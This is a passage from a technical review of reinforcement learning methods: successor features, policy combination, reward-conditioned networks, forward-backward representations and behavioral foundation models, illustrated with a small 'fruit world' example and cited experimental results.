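The right features do not guarantee a useful set of policies. Barreto and colleagues illustrate this by reversing the sign of every training reward in the 3D room. The four rewards still span the same space, but the best policy for each is now to stand still. When the agent is given a positive reward, it can express that reward exactly, but it has no useful policies to combine. It would go for an object only if it could reach it in a single step, because it predicts the outcome of each step as if it will stand still afterwards.

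The original paper suggested storing a new policy only when its weights are far enough from those already in the set. By the second theorem, covering the whole space of weights closely enough would guarantee any desired performance. But the bound is loose, so this would store more policies than necessary. In the fruit world, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the agent would need about 280 policies to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, although three are enough.

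Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, showed how to find such a small set. They noticed that the problem is equivalent to one in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where each feature is an objective and the agent does not know in advance how much each will matter. Researchers in that field look for a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every possible weighting. If the agent stores such a set, GPI is optimal for every reward that is a linear combination of the features with permitted weights, because one of the stored policies is already optimal and GPI never does worse than any of them.

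Their algorithm, an extension of an earlier one called optimistic linear support, builds the set one policy at a time. It starts with the extreme weights, which put everything on one feature. It then looks for corner weights, where the best stored policy changes from one to another. An earlier theorem shows that the largest gap between the best stored policy and the true optimum always lies at one of these corners, so the agent need not look anywhere else. To decide which corner to try first, the algorithm computes the highest value that the results so far would allow there (hence "optimistic") and picks the corner with the most room for improvement. In the fruit world it runs as follows:

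| Apple and berry weights | Reason for trying them | Best stored policy earns | Optimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Extreme | none stored yet | 1.45 | Store the apple policy |
| (0, 1) | Extreme | 0 | 1.8 | Store the berry policy |
| (0.55, 0.45) | Apple and berry policies tie | 0.80 | 1.08 | Store the basket policy |
| (0.4, 0.6) | Basket and berry policies tie | 1.08 | 1.08 | Nothing to add |
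| (0.74, 0.26) | Apple and basket policies tie | 1.08 | 1.08 | Nothing to add |

The set cannot be improved at any corner, so it is complete. With the basket policy in the set, GPI at weights (1, 1) gives Down its correct value of 2.16.

The agent can also stop early, because GPI can make up for some of the missing policies. In a standard test where a submarine weighs treasure value against travel time, Alegre and colleagues found that GPI over only three stored policies reproduced the full coverage set. On a robot arm with four targets, their method solved the problem after five policies, while the alternatives had not matched it after three times as many. One alternative, which always trained on the reward that its existing policies handled worst, led at first in the four rooms but then stopped improving.

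The guarantee applies to weights that are never negative and sum to 1. Weights with a different positive sum can be rescaled to sum to 1 without changing the best policy, but multiplying by a positive number can't make a negative weight positive. To cover a negative weight on berries, which makes an agent avoid them, a designer would have to add a second berry feature with its sign reversed.

Alver and Precup (2021) make a different proposal, which relies on negative weights, in *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer Using Generalized Policy Updates*. A behavior basis is a set of policies chosen so that combining them handles many tasks. The usual choice is one policy per feature, trained with a positive weight on that feature and zero on the rest, so the policy is neither rewarded nor penalized for picking up other items. Alver and Precup instead gave the other features negative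 weights, so each policy learned to collect one type of item and avoid the others.

They proved that with n features, n of these policies are enough for GPI to earn the highest possible total reward for any weights. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and features that the agent can collect independently of one another. It also ignores discounting, so it doesn't distinguish between collecting everything quickly and slowly. In a 10 × 10 grid with two types of item, the two policies performed well across the range of weights they tested. The usual pair failed when one type was worth having and the other worth avoiding. Adding more policies to the new pair made no difference.

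The fruit world shows why the assumptions matter. An agent that trains there on weights of (1, −1) and (−1, 1) learns exactly the apple and berry policies, and GPI over those two misses the basket. The proof does not apply because the run ends after one room, so the agent cannot collect all the apples and then all the berries. When Alegre and colleagues tried the method in the four rooms with discounting, it performed poorly, which they attribute to its design for undiscounted reward.

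### Covering more rewards with fewer policies

The number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Successor Feature Sets*, Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) replace the list of policies with the set of all feature totals that any policy could achieve from each state. Their agent computes this set by working backwards and combining every action with every possible continuation. At the junction in the fruit world, the set would include the basket's (1.08, 1.08) from the start. The agent can then use the set to find the exact best policy for any new weights. But the computation requires an accurate model of the environment, and their implementation works only in small environments.

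A more practical approach is the option keyboard, a 2019 method that keeps GPI but uses a second policy, the meta-policy, to choose the weights in each state. In the name, the stored policies are the keys and each choice of weights is a chord. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025), Alegre, Barreto and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the meta-policy and the stored policies together. They proved that the result is optimal for every task a coverage set can handle, with no more stored policies than the coverage set and often fewer, and that it can also solve some tasks whose reward is not a weighted sum of the features. In their experiments it outperformed methods based on ordinary GPI, by a margin that grew with the number of features. However, the agent has to train the meta-policy beforehand.

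The fruit world shows how changing the weights can help. With only the apple and berry policies stored, GPI doesn't go Down at the junction under any positive weights, but it does under weights of (−1, −0.1). With those weights, going Down and then following the berry policy yields 1.17 berries and no apples, for a value of −0.117, compared with −0.18 for Right and at best −1.09 for Left. If the meta-policy then switches to (1, 1) in room C, the agent takes the basket and earns the full 2.16.

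This makes it harder to read an agent's goal from its weights. The agent's reward is positive for both kinds of fruit, yet the weights that produce its best move at the junction are negative for both. Those weights steer the stored policies, while the weights that describe the task are a separate input that only the meta-policy receives.

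## Networks that take the reward weights as an input

A stored set of policies has to grow as the rewards become more varied, and GPI does not use the fact that similar rewards often require similar behavior. An agent can instead use a single neural network that takes the reward weights and the state as inputs, so that one set of parameters is used for every reward.

### Universal value functions

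*Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) proposed value functions that take a goal as an extra input. When the goal is a set of reward weights w, the function is Q(s, a, w), the value of taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible under w. The network learns from some settings of w and has to generalize to the rest.

How well the network generalizes depends on how smoothly the values change with the weights. In the fruit world, Down is worth 1.17 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), while Left is worth 1.45 and 0.9. A network that interpolated linearly between these points would predict 1.17 for Down and 1.175 for Left at (0.5, 0.5), so the agent would go Left. The true values there are 1.08 for Down and 0.95 for Left, so Down is the better choice. The predictions are too high because they count both the apples and the berries in each room, but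 the agent can take only one item. To correct them, the network needs training on weights in between.

The network that Schaul and colleagues favored has two streams. One turns the state into a short vector, the other turns the goal into one, and the value is their dot product. This resembles ψ·w, except that the entries have no assigned meaning such as "apples". The researchers first arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and factored the table into short vectors. They then trained one stream to produce the state vectors and the other to produce the goal vectors, which was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly.

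In a small grid with deadly lava squares, a network trained on half of the goals also produced useful policies for the other half. Goals in an unfamiliar region were harder. After training on goals in three of four rooms, the network scored 24% on goals in the fourth, where 0% is random behavior and 100% is optimal. Learning directly from rewards was also prone to instability, because the network was trained toward its own estimates while generalizing across goals.

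### Separating the choice of policy from its evaluation

The weights in Q(s, a, w) have two roles. They determine how much each feature is worth, and they also determine which policy the agent will follow after the current action. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, gave each role its own input:

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w.

Here z is the set of weights for which the policy is optimal, and w is the set used to evaluate the outcome. The network learns ψ(s, a, z), the features to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the best policy for z. Setting z = w gives a universal value function again.

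This separation lets the agent apply GPI to the policies for any set C of weights z, not just the weights it trained on.

The separation also helps with training, because the task weights w don't appear in the Bellman equation for ψ. The equation is the same as before, except that the next action is the best one under z. An agent can therefore gather experience while pursuing one reward and use it to learn policies for others. If an apple-lover in the fruit world sometimes explores room C, it can learn ψ = (1.08, 1.08) for Down at z = (1, 1), which includes the basket, without ever receiving a reward for berries.

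Borsa and colleagues demonstrated this with a traveler who wants coffee, food or some mixture of the two. The best café and the best restaurant are easy to find, but finding places that serve both takes some research. GPI over the coffee policy and the food policy was suboptimal for most mixtures, even with exact successor features, because neither policy does that research. A network that trained on the same two tasks but learned policies for randomly drawn z came close to optimal.

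The larger test used the 3D room and the four training tasks from Barreto and colleagues' 2018 experiments. The agent learned policies for z drawn from close around the weights of those tasks. The researchers then gave it new weights, some of them negative, and allowed no further learning. They compared three choices of C:

| Policies compared at each step | Source of generalization | Result on unseen tasks |
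|---|---|---|
| Only z = w, the new weights | Interpolation by the network | Better than ordinary universal value functions |
| The four training policies | GPI | Clearly better than interpolation alone |
| All five | Both | Better than interpolation alone, but sometimes worse than the four training policies, especially with negative rewards |

Prediction error may explain the last result, even though GPI over a larger set has a stronger guarantee. As in the earlier bound, the possible loss depends on both prediction error and the distance between w and the nearest z in C. Adding z = w reduces the distance to zero, but it can increase the error if the network has had little training near those weights.

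The researchers then drew z from a wider region around the same four tasks. Interpolation improved considerably and almost matched GPI, although they averaged this comparison over only three runs. So GPI's advantage in the first test came partly from training the network on a narrow range of z.

### Training one network on many rewards

A network that receives the weights can learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. Stanford CS 224R's *Multi-Task and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* explains that a designer can treat the task description as part of the state, which turns many tasks into one. The tasks then share the network's parameters, and they can also share experience through what researchers call relabeling. For example, a soccer robot that makes a good pass while trying to shoot can store the same steps as passing practice, with the rewards recomputed.

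Training on different rewards moves shared parameters in different directions. If raising one parameter makes the agent more likely to go Left in the fruit world, training with apple weights raises it and training with berry weights lowers it. A network that receives the weights as an input can learn to go Left only for apple weights, but many of its parameters still affect both cases. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes the problem in terms of gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. The total gradient is the sum of the tasks' gradients. Two of these conflict when their cosine similarity is negative, meaning that a small step that helps one task hurts the other.

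*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed removing the conflicting part. If the gradients gᵢ and gⱼ conflict, the method replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ·gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ.

For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8) conflict because their dot product is −0.6. The formula changes the first gradient to (0.64, 0.48), which is at right angles to the second, so the two no longer conflict.

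In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained value networks of up to a billion parameters on benchmarks with more than 280 tasks in total. Conflicts between tasks became rarer as the networks grew, so larger networks may need fewer measures to prevent them. Giving the network a learned vector for each task worked better than giving each task its own output layer. The researchers also had to stop tasks with large rewards from dominating training, so they rescaled the rewards and had the network predict a distribution over values instead of a single number.

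Studies of language models disagree about how much reinforcement learning on different subjects conflicts. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and code. Reinforcement learning on one subject after another raised its scores by an average of 24.9%, while supervised fine-tuning on example answers in the same sequence lowered them by 23.1%. The parameter changes from reinforcement learning were small, and those for different subjects were almost exactly at right angles. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to scoring each answer against the average of its group, which cancels any part of the update common to the whole group. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), however, found that gradient conflicts did limit reinforcement learning on a mixture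 of subjects. It looked for conflicts within individual parts of the network, which a comparison of all the parameters at once could miss.

Neither result shows what happens when the reward weights change but the world stays the same. A model can improve at both mathematics and coding without contradiction because the problems are different inputs. When only the reward weights change, an agent that prefers apples and one that prefers berries need different actions at the same junction.

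*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) describes an agent that acts only under its original reward but stores the components of that reward, such as progress and effort. During training, the agent recomputes the rewards of stored steps under other reward settings and receives each setting as an input. In one version, the researchers multiplied each coefficient by a random factor between 0.25 and 4, and used the original reward for half of the updates. This improved learning on the original reward across a set of 23 simulated control tasks.

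Simulated animals and humanoids also changed their running speed, standing height or level of effort without further training when the researchers changed only the reward input. The results were comparable to those of an agent that had gathered experience under all the rewards. Removing the reward input while still training on many rewards lowered performance by up to 40%. An agent without this input can only learn a compromise. In the fruit world, it would take the basket every time if apple and berry weights were equally common.

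The method works poorly for behaviors that the original policy rarely comes near, because the agent never explores under the other rewards. When the alternative rewards were whole tasks, such as walking and standing, the agent reached at most about 40% of optimal performance on a new task without fine-tuning, even for the best-matched pairs.

An agent that receives the weights does not necessarily follow them. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, measured whether raising the weight on an objective raised the return from it, using a rank correlation from −1 to 1. In Tetris, the correlations for three objectives were between 0.70 and 0.87. In a multiplayer battle game, the correlation for destroying towers was only 0.06. For one objective in Snake it was −0.66, so raising the weight tended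 to lower the return from that objective. A standard measure of the range of good outcomes an agent achieves did not reveal this problem. In two of the three games, an agent with no weight input scored higher on that measure than the agent that had it.

One possible cause is how the agent relabels its experience. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hopping robot that falls over within a few dozen steps, whatever weights it receives. If training replaces the requested weights with the trade-off the robot actually achieved, nearly all the stored experience ends up with similar weights, and the network gets little practice with others. Drawing the new weights from a fixed range, as Nauman and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

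Language models can use the same design. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes a model that receives the weights of several objectives along with the text so far, so that users can choose their own trade-offs. The standard training objective is the expected return over all possible weights, which can be high even if the model does badly for some of them.

### Inferring the weights from rewards

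So far the agent has received the weights directly. Often it has only examples of steps and their rewards, and must infer the weights by regression, usually ordinary least squares:

ŵ = argmin E[(φ·w − r)²] = (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹ E[φr].

The second form requires that no feature be a weighted sum of the others. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the examples have no noise, the result is exact. In the fruit world, one step with an apple and one with a berry would be enough.

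When the reward is outside the span of the features, the agent's behavior depends on which examples it has. Suppose the only reward is 1 for taking the basket. No weights can express this, because any weights that reward the basket also reward apples or berries on their own. With one example of each of the nine possible moves, least squares gives weights of about (0.24, 0.11). The predicted reward for the basket is 0.41 instead of 1, but the agent still goes Down and takes it. If the examples include the two berries in room B three times instead of once, the weights become (0.26, 0.05), and the agent goes Left, takes the half apple and earns nothing. The extra examples were accurate, but fitting them better made the berry weight too low.

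Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, analyze this kind of failure. (A behavioral foundation model is an agent pretrained without rewards that can then act on a new reward at once.) Let r be the true reward and r̂ the inferred one. Let M and M̂ be the expected discounted visits to each state under the best policy for each. The agent's loss from following the wrong policy is (M − M̂)·r. Since M̂ comes from the best policy for r̂, (M − M̂)·r̂ cannot be positive, and subtracting it gives

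loss ≤ (M − M̂)·(r − r̂) ≤ (total difference in visits) × (largest error in reward).

The loss is therefore zero if the inferred reward is exact, or if it is wrong but leads to the same visits, as with the first set of examples above. Least squares, by contrast, minimizes only the errors in reward.

The agent can't compute the difference in visits without already knowing the best policy. Tu and colleagues therefore use a substitute, on the assumption that good policies spend more time in states with high rewards. They divide the examples into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N, start from the least-squares weights, and adjust them to reduce

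log Σ_G exp(−φ·w) + log Σ_N exp(φ·w) + λE[(φ·w − φ·ŵ)²].

The first two terms raise the predicted rewards in G and lower those in N, most strongly for examples that are out of order. The last term keeps the predictions close to those of least squares. The method also rescales the weights to length 1, which does not change the best policy. On the second set of fruit examples with λ = 0, it gives a berry weight about 0.4 times the apple weight, and the agent takes the basket again.

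On nine navigation and manipulation tasks, averaged over five ways of learning features, the method raised the success rate from 28.7% to 35.1%. It also improved results on 42 of 45 tasks for a simulated humanoid. Adding features did not remove the need for better inference. In one maze, with the same number of reward examples, least squares succeeded 74% of the time with 50 features but only 9% with 500, while the new method stayed near 80% or above. However, the best λ depended on how common high rewards were, and the link between rewards and visits is an empirical pattern that can fail.

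Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, drop the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum. One network turns a sample of states and their rewards into a vector z, and another predicts the rewards of other states from z. The researchers trained both on random rewards, some for reaching a single state and others computed by random linear functions or small random neural networks. They then trained a policy that takes z as an input to maximize these rewards. The agent did well both at reaching goals and on rewards for things such as running speed, whereas earlier methods tended to do well on only one of the two. The rewards it can handle depend on which random rewards it trained on, and an individual entry of z need not represent the value of any particular thing, such as an apple.

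### The current goal as an input

All these agents take the current goal as an input, and their trained parameters let them pursue any goal in the family. De las Heras Molins and colleagues changed the reward weights halfway through a game of Tetris, so that they favored rotating pieces instead of dropping them quickly and making combinations. The agent soon began rotating pieces much more often, although its parameters had not changed. Nauman, Cygan and colleagues also tried adapting their 2025 agent to new tasks by changing its task vector and freezing every other parameter.

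If an agent stores only action values and was trained to prefer apples, that preference is part of every value it has learned. An agent that takes the reward weights as an input can switch to preferring berries without relearning, as long as its training covered berry weights and its behavior depends on the input. Its parameters still reflect the rewards it trained on, because those rewards determine which goals it can pursue well, but the parameters need not favor any one of those goals when the input changes.

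## Representations learned without any reward

Every agent described so far relied on someone's guess about future rewards. A designer chose the features, the training rewards, or a distribution for drawing random rewards. Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning try to avoid these guesses. They train an agent on its experience of an environment without using any rewards. They then want the agent to produce a good policy for any reward they name, without further training or planning.

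With unlimited computation, an agent could prepare for any reward by listing every possible one up to some precision and learning the best policy for each in advance, as *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) points out. In the fruit world, ten reward levels for each of the nine state-action pairs would give a billion possible rewards. A practical method has to use what the policies have in common. For example, an agent that can get from a to b and from b to c already knows a way from a to c.

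### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed the forward-backward (FB) representation. It is built on the successor measure, which extends the successor representation to continuous states and to state-action pairs. For a policy π, Mπ(s, a; s⁺, a⁺) is the expected discounted number of times the agent will take action a⁺ in state s⁺ if it starts by taking a in s and then follows π. (In a continuous world the agent almost never returns to exactly the same point, so there the measure gives the discounted time spent in a region.)

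The method describes this measure with two learned vectors of d numbers each:

M(s, a; s⁺, a⁺) = F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺, a⁺) × ρ(s⁺, a⁺).

The forward representation F describes where the agent will go from one state-action pair, and the backward representation B describes how the agent can reach a second pair. When F·B is large, the second pair is easy to reach from the first. The factor ρ is the second pair's share of the training data. The task vector z, which has d numbers like F and B, determines which policy the agent follows.

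Once someone specifies a reward r, the agent computes its task vector by averaging B over the training data, weighted by reward:

z = E[r(s, a) B(s, a)].

If the only reward is at one goal, z is B at that goal, up to a scale that makes no difference. The agent then acts by

π(s) = argmaxₐ F(s, a, z)·z.

To see why this works, write the action value of the policy for z as a sum over future visits, each multiplied by its reward:

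Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a; s⁺, a⁺) r(s⁺, a⁺) = F(s, a, z)·Σ ρ(s⁺, a⁺) r(s⁺, a⁺) B(s⁺, a⁺) = F(s, a, z)·z.

So F·z is the value of following the policy for z under the reward r. That policy already takes the action with the highest F·z in every state, so policy improvement would not change it, which means it is optimal. This is Touati and Ollivier's main theorem: if the factorization is exact for every z, the agent has an optimal policy for every bounded reward, and F·z gives the optimal action values.

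In the fruit world, a table is enough for an exact factorization. If the nine state-action pairs appear equally often in the data, ρ is 1/9 for each. B for each pair can then be a list of nine numbers, with a 9 in that pair's position and zeros elsewhere. With this choice, z is the list of the nine rewards, and F(s, a, z) lists the expected visits to each pair under the best policy for those rewards. If an apple and a berry are each worth 1, the entry of z for the basket is 2.4. F for Down has a 1 for the step Down and 0.9 for the basket, so F·z is 0.9 × 2.4 = 2.16, and the agent goes Down and takes the basket. The agent could also handle a bonus for walking into room C.

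In larger worlds F and B are neural networks, which the agent trains with a Bellman equation for visits. For each update it takes one step from its data (action a in state s, leading to s′), an unrelated pair (s⁺, a⁺) from elsewhere in the data, and a random z. It then reduces

[F(s, a, z)·B(s⁺, a⁺) − γF(s′, a′, z)·B(s⁺, a⁺)]² − 2F(s, a, z)·B(s, a),

where a′ is the next action under the policy for z, and the update treats the term with γ as a fixed target. The squared part makes the prediction from this step agree with the discounted prediction from the next one. The last part raises F·B for the pair the agent is in now, since that counts as a visit. Constant features caused the collapse described earlier for learned successor features, but here setting F and B to zero does not solve the equation, because the agent certainly visits the pair it is in.

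Touati and Ollivier tested the method in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman, where the agent saw only the screen. With a large enough d, the agent reached goals about as reliably as agents trained specifically to reach goals. After training, it could also take on tasks that those agents cannot. To reach a goal while avoiding certain places, it subtracted a multiple of B at those places from B at the goal. To head for the nearer of two goals, it added their B vectors. This second task is a useful check because the optimal values for "either goal" are not a weighted sum of the values for each. Touati and Ollivier give example routes for these harder tasks, but no scores.

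### What a finite dimension leaves out

A vector of d numbers cannot hold every detail of a reward. If a reward is uncorrelated with every entry of B, then z is zero and the agent behaves as if there were no reward. For example, if d is 2 and B counts only apples and berries, a bonus for stepping Down adds nothing to z, because B is zero on that step.

Touati and colleagues show that with a finite d, FB guarantees an optimal policy only for rewards in the span of B. Successor features have the same limit. F consists of the successor features for a rescaled B, so the agent acts on a least-squares approximation of the reward, as in the previous section. FB differs in that it learns the features together with the predictions. It keeps the features that best describe where the agent can go, and a designer can increase d without devising new ones.

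The approximation is more likely to preserve some details of the reward than others. Touati and Ollivier expected a small d to preserve long-range structure and blur local detail, because patterns that persist over many steps contribute most to the successor measure. In one maze, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and a map of its values was blurrier than with d = 75. The approximation is still sensible. An agent in a physical world barely moves in a single step, so nearly every state has its own distinct future over that step, and a few numbers describe it badly. After many steps, the starting point usually matters much less, and a few numbers can describe the differences that remain.

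The theorem's guarantee also weakens gradually as the error in F·B grows. If the average error over the data is at most ε for every starting pair, the policy's return is below optimal by at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, an average error of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 0.3.

Touati and colleagues made the first broad comparison of ways to choose features without rewards. They tested FB and ten kinds of successor features on 13 tasks in four simulated environments, using datasets that exploring agents had collected. The agents inferred most tasks from 10,000 examples of rewards. On average, FB scored 81% of what a standard algorithm achieved when it trained on the same data with the task's rewards included. Successor features based on eigenfunctions of the graph Laplacian came second, with 74%. These eigenfunctions are patterns over the states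 that change as little as possible from one step to the next. The other features, including several trained to reconstruct states or predict the next one, did well in some environments and badly in others.

An example from the same work shows how much the choice of features matters. An agent moves left or right, one position at a time, around a circle of n positions. Two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough to reach any goal optimally, however large n is, whereas giving each position its own feature would take n features. By contrast, the horizontal and vertical coordinates x and y fully describe a position in a maze but make poor features, because a reward of the form ax + by always increases in one direction and so can't single out a goal in the middle.

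### Doubts about exactness and convergence

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) argue that agents cannot in practice learn a representation for all rewards, which was the aim stated in the title of the 2021 paper. In a finite world, the table of expected visits always has full rank, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. An exact factorization therefore needs d to be at least the number of state-action pairs, which is nine in the fruit world and infinite in any continuous one. For any smaller d, some rewards make the predicted optimal values arbitrarily far off. With the apple-and-berry B, for example, a bonus of a million for stepping Down still gives a z of zero.

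The earlier work had acknowledged that a finite d loses information, so this part of the objection mostly makes a known limit precise. The doubt about whether training converges is more serious. Ordinary policy evaluation converges because each update shrinks the error by a factor of γ. In FB, the predictions F depend on the policy and the policy depends on F, so both change together and the usual proof no longer applies. Zheng and colleagues leave open whether training converges.

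FB made persistent errors in a world with only three states and three actions, where the right answers could be calculated. After 100,000 updates, its predictions of visits (relative to the data) were still off by about 0.04, and its policies differed measurably from the optimal ones.

Their alternative, one-step FB, learns F and B only for the policy that collected the data. F no longer takes z as an input, so the target of the predictions stays fixed. The agent still computes z from the reward and takes the action with the highest F·z. In the three-state world, all of its errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 updates, more than 100,000 times smaller than FB's error on visits. However, one-step FB solves an easier problem, because it predicts the consequences of a single policy instead of those of the best policy for each reward.

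The drawback is that the agent makes only one round of policy improvement. If the data in the fruit world came from random choices, a one-step agent would miss the basket, as the random-walk agents did. The table shows how this trade-off affects scores on standard benchmarks (higher is better).

| Simulated environment | FB | One-step FB | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
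| Running "cheetah" | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Ant robot, maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Handling several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving a cube, from images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Handling several objects, from images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Zheng and colleagues give the average improvement over FB as 24% in their summary and as a factor of 1.4 alongside these results. Much of the improvement comes from two environments, the four-legged robot and the robot arm. In the other eight, the ratios average about 1.18. One-step FB also did poorly on most of the goal-reaching tasks that did not use images, where the best methods explicitly learn distances to goals. So the results support the claim that the simpler method performs nearly as well as FB or better, at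 least on these benchmarks. They don't show that either method works well for nearly all rewards, and both appear able to fail almost completely on some, given a score of 3 for moving a cube.

### The best features for an unknown reward

If an agent has room for only d features, it would help to know which ones to learn. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived an answer for agents that stay close to a reference policy, usually the one that collected the data. The agent pays a penalty for departing from this policy, with a strength T. When T is large, an agent that acts on estimated values Q̂ has a return (after the penalty) of approximately

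G₀ + (‖Q‖² − ‖Q̂ − Q‖²) / (2T(1 − γ)).

G₀ is the reference policy's return, and Q is its true action values under the new reward. The norm ‖·‖ measures only differences between the actions available in the same state, so adding 5 to the value of every action in a room changes neither the norm nor the choice of action.

The most useful features are therefore the reward patterns that, for a given overall size, create the largest differences between actions. A constant reward creates no differences, so a feature for it would be useless.

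Ollivier averaged the return over each of three families of random rewards. The first gives every state-action pair its own random reward, the second puts a single reward at a random goal, and the third scatters a few rewards of random size and sign. The best features were the same for all three families, even though the tasks are quite different.

The discount factor γ determines which features are best, and so which details of a reward are worth keeping. Let M₀ = (I − γP)⁻¹ be the reference policy's successor representation, and let M₀* be its time-reversed counterpart, which counts past visits instead of future ones. In a deterministic world, as γ approaches 1, the best features are the leading eigenfunctions of M₀ + M₀*. These vary slowly across the environment, so they carry long-range information, such as which end of a building the reward is in. As γ approaches 0, the best features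 carry short-range information, because an agent that cares only about the next reward only needs to know which available action gives more reward.

The same analysis shows that an agent can't identify useful features by measuring how well its estimated values satisfy the Bellman equation for random rewards and keeping the features with the smallest error. For dense random rewards and random goals, the average squared error depends only on the number of independent features. In a world with nine state-action pairs, any two independent features leave an average squared error of 7, whether they are useful or not.

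The optimal features are close, but generally not identical, to those that FB and the Laplacian method learn. This similarity may explain why these two methods did best in the 2022 comparison. The result is approximate, with an error that shrinks as 1/T², and Ollivier notes that it is unclear how well it holds for agents that depart further from the reference policy. All three families of rewards also depend on how often each state appears in the data. There is no algorithm yet for learning the optimal features.

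Another way around the limit is to stop requiring z to be a linear summary of the reward. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025) describes FB-AWARE, a variant of FB in which the fine-grained task features depend on coarser ones. For instance, an agent could first encode roughly where a reward is and then use features suited to that area.

### Behavioral foundation models

Reward-free agents like these are the behavioral foundation models mentioned earlier. The name is an analogy with large language models, with the reward as the prompt. The clearest demonstrations so far use simulated humanoids, which are hard to control because they have many joints and fall over easily.

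Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) built Meta Motivo, a behavioral foundation model from Meta, in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*. FB alone was not enough because, with a finite d, it has little basis for favoring one kind of behavior over another. When the data cover the environment poorly, it tends to collapse to a few policies that do badly on the tasks people want. Random exploration seldom produces useful data for a humanoid, since most ways of moving its joints make it fall.

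The researchers therefore added a large collection of recorded human movements, without labels for the actions or the purpose. They turn each recording into a task vector by averaging B over its states, which gives the vector for a reward that pays for being in those states. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the recordings from the humanoid's own movements. The policy then maximizes

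F(s, a, z)·z + αQ_D(s, a, z),

where Q_D is the expected future reward for passing as a recording, and α sets how much that counts.

The choice of task vectors in training also favors useful behavior. Some come from the recordings, some from individual states the humanoid has reached, and the rest are random. Tirinzoni and colleagues chose this mixture to give more of the network's capacity to meaningful tasks, although in theory any distribution that covers all task vectors would do. The finished model can imitate a movement, reach a pose or maximize a reward without further training. It was competitive with methods trained for each task and did better than earlier reward-free methods.

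Simpler ways of learning features may work just as well. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) train features to predict the features of the next few states, given the agent's actions. This works poorly on its own because the features of different states become more and more alike during training, which shrinks the range of rewards they can express. To prevent this, they add a penalty that keeps the features different from one another. They then freeze the features and train the policies.

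With 512 features, their method's average score was higher than FB's on 9 of 16 simulated tasks and lower on 7, so neither was clearly better. On a humanoid's 45 tasks, it was again competitive with more complex methods. Its advantage was clearer on data covering only a narrow range of behavior, where it beat the alternatives on five of six tasks. FB learns by estimating what would happen if the agent followed other policies, and narrow data contain few examples of the actions those policies would take. Predicting the next state, by contrast, uses only actions in the data. This may also explain the uneven results for similar features in the 2022 comparison, which had no such penalty for that method.

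All of these models need examples of the reward before they can act on it. If the reward is a person's reaction, for example, the agent has to act first to find out what it is. Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, let the model explore by choosing its own task vectors. At each step, the agent picks the z that maximizes

ψ(s, z)·ẑ + √β × (uncertainty about the features in ψ(s, z)),

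where ψ(s, z) is the successor features of the policy for z, ẑ is the current estimate of the true task vector, and β sets how much the agent explores. The uncertainty is high when the policy would lead to features the agent has seldom seen. In a 9 × 9 grid with noisy rewards, the agent was following the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps, without any retraining.

The agent explores only what its features can distinguish. When each feature represented a block of squares, the agent visited every block but had no reason to visit every square. Bagot and colleagues note that the method cannot find a reward that depends on something the features leave out.

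Reward-free training alone does not prepare an agent for a different environment. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, trained behavioral foundation models in a grid whose squares they could rearrange. The models adapted to new rewards in one fixed layout, regardless of how many rewards the researchers tested, but failed when training included several layouts. In a simulated humanoid that copied recorded movements, training under varying wind and gravity raised the average error in joint positions from 117.2 to 132.7, because the model learned a compromise between the conditions. Adding a network that infers the current conditions from recent experience reduced the error to 121.5.

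### Which rewards a reward-free agent still favors

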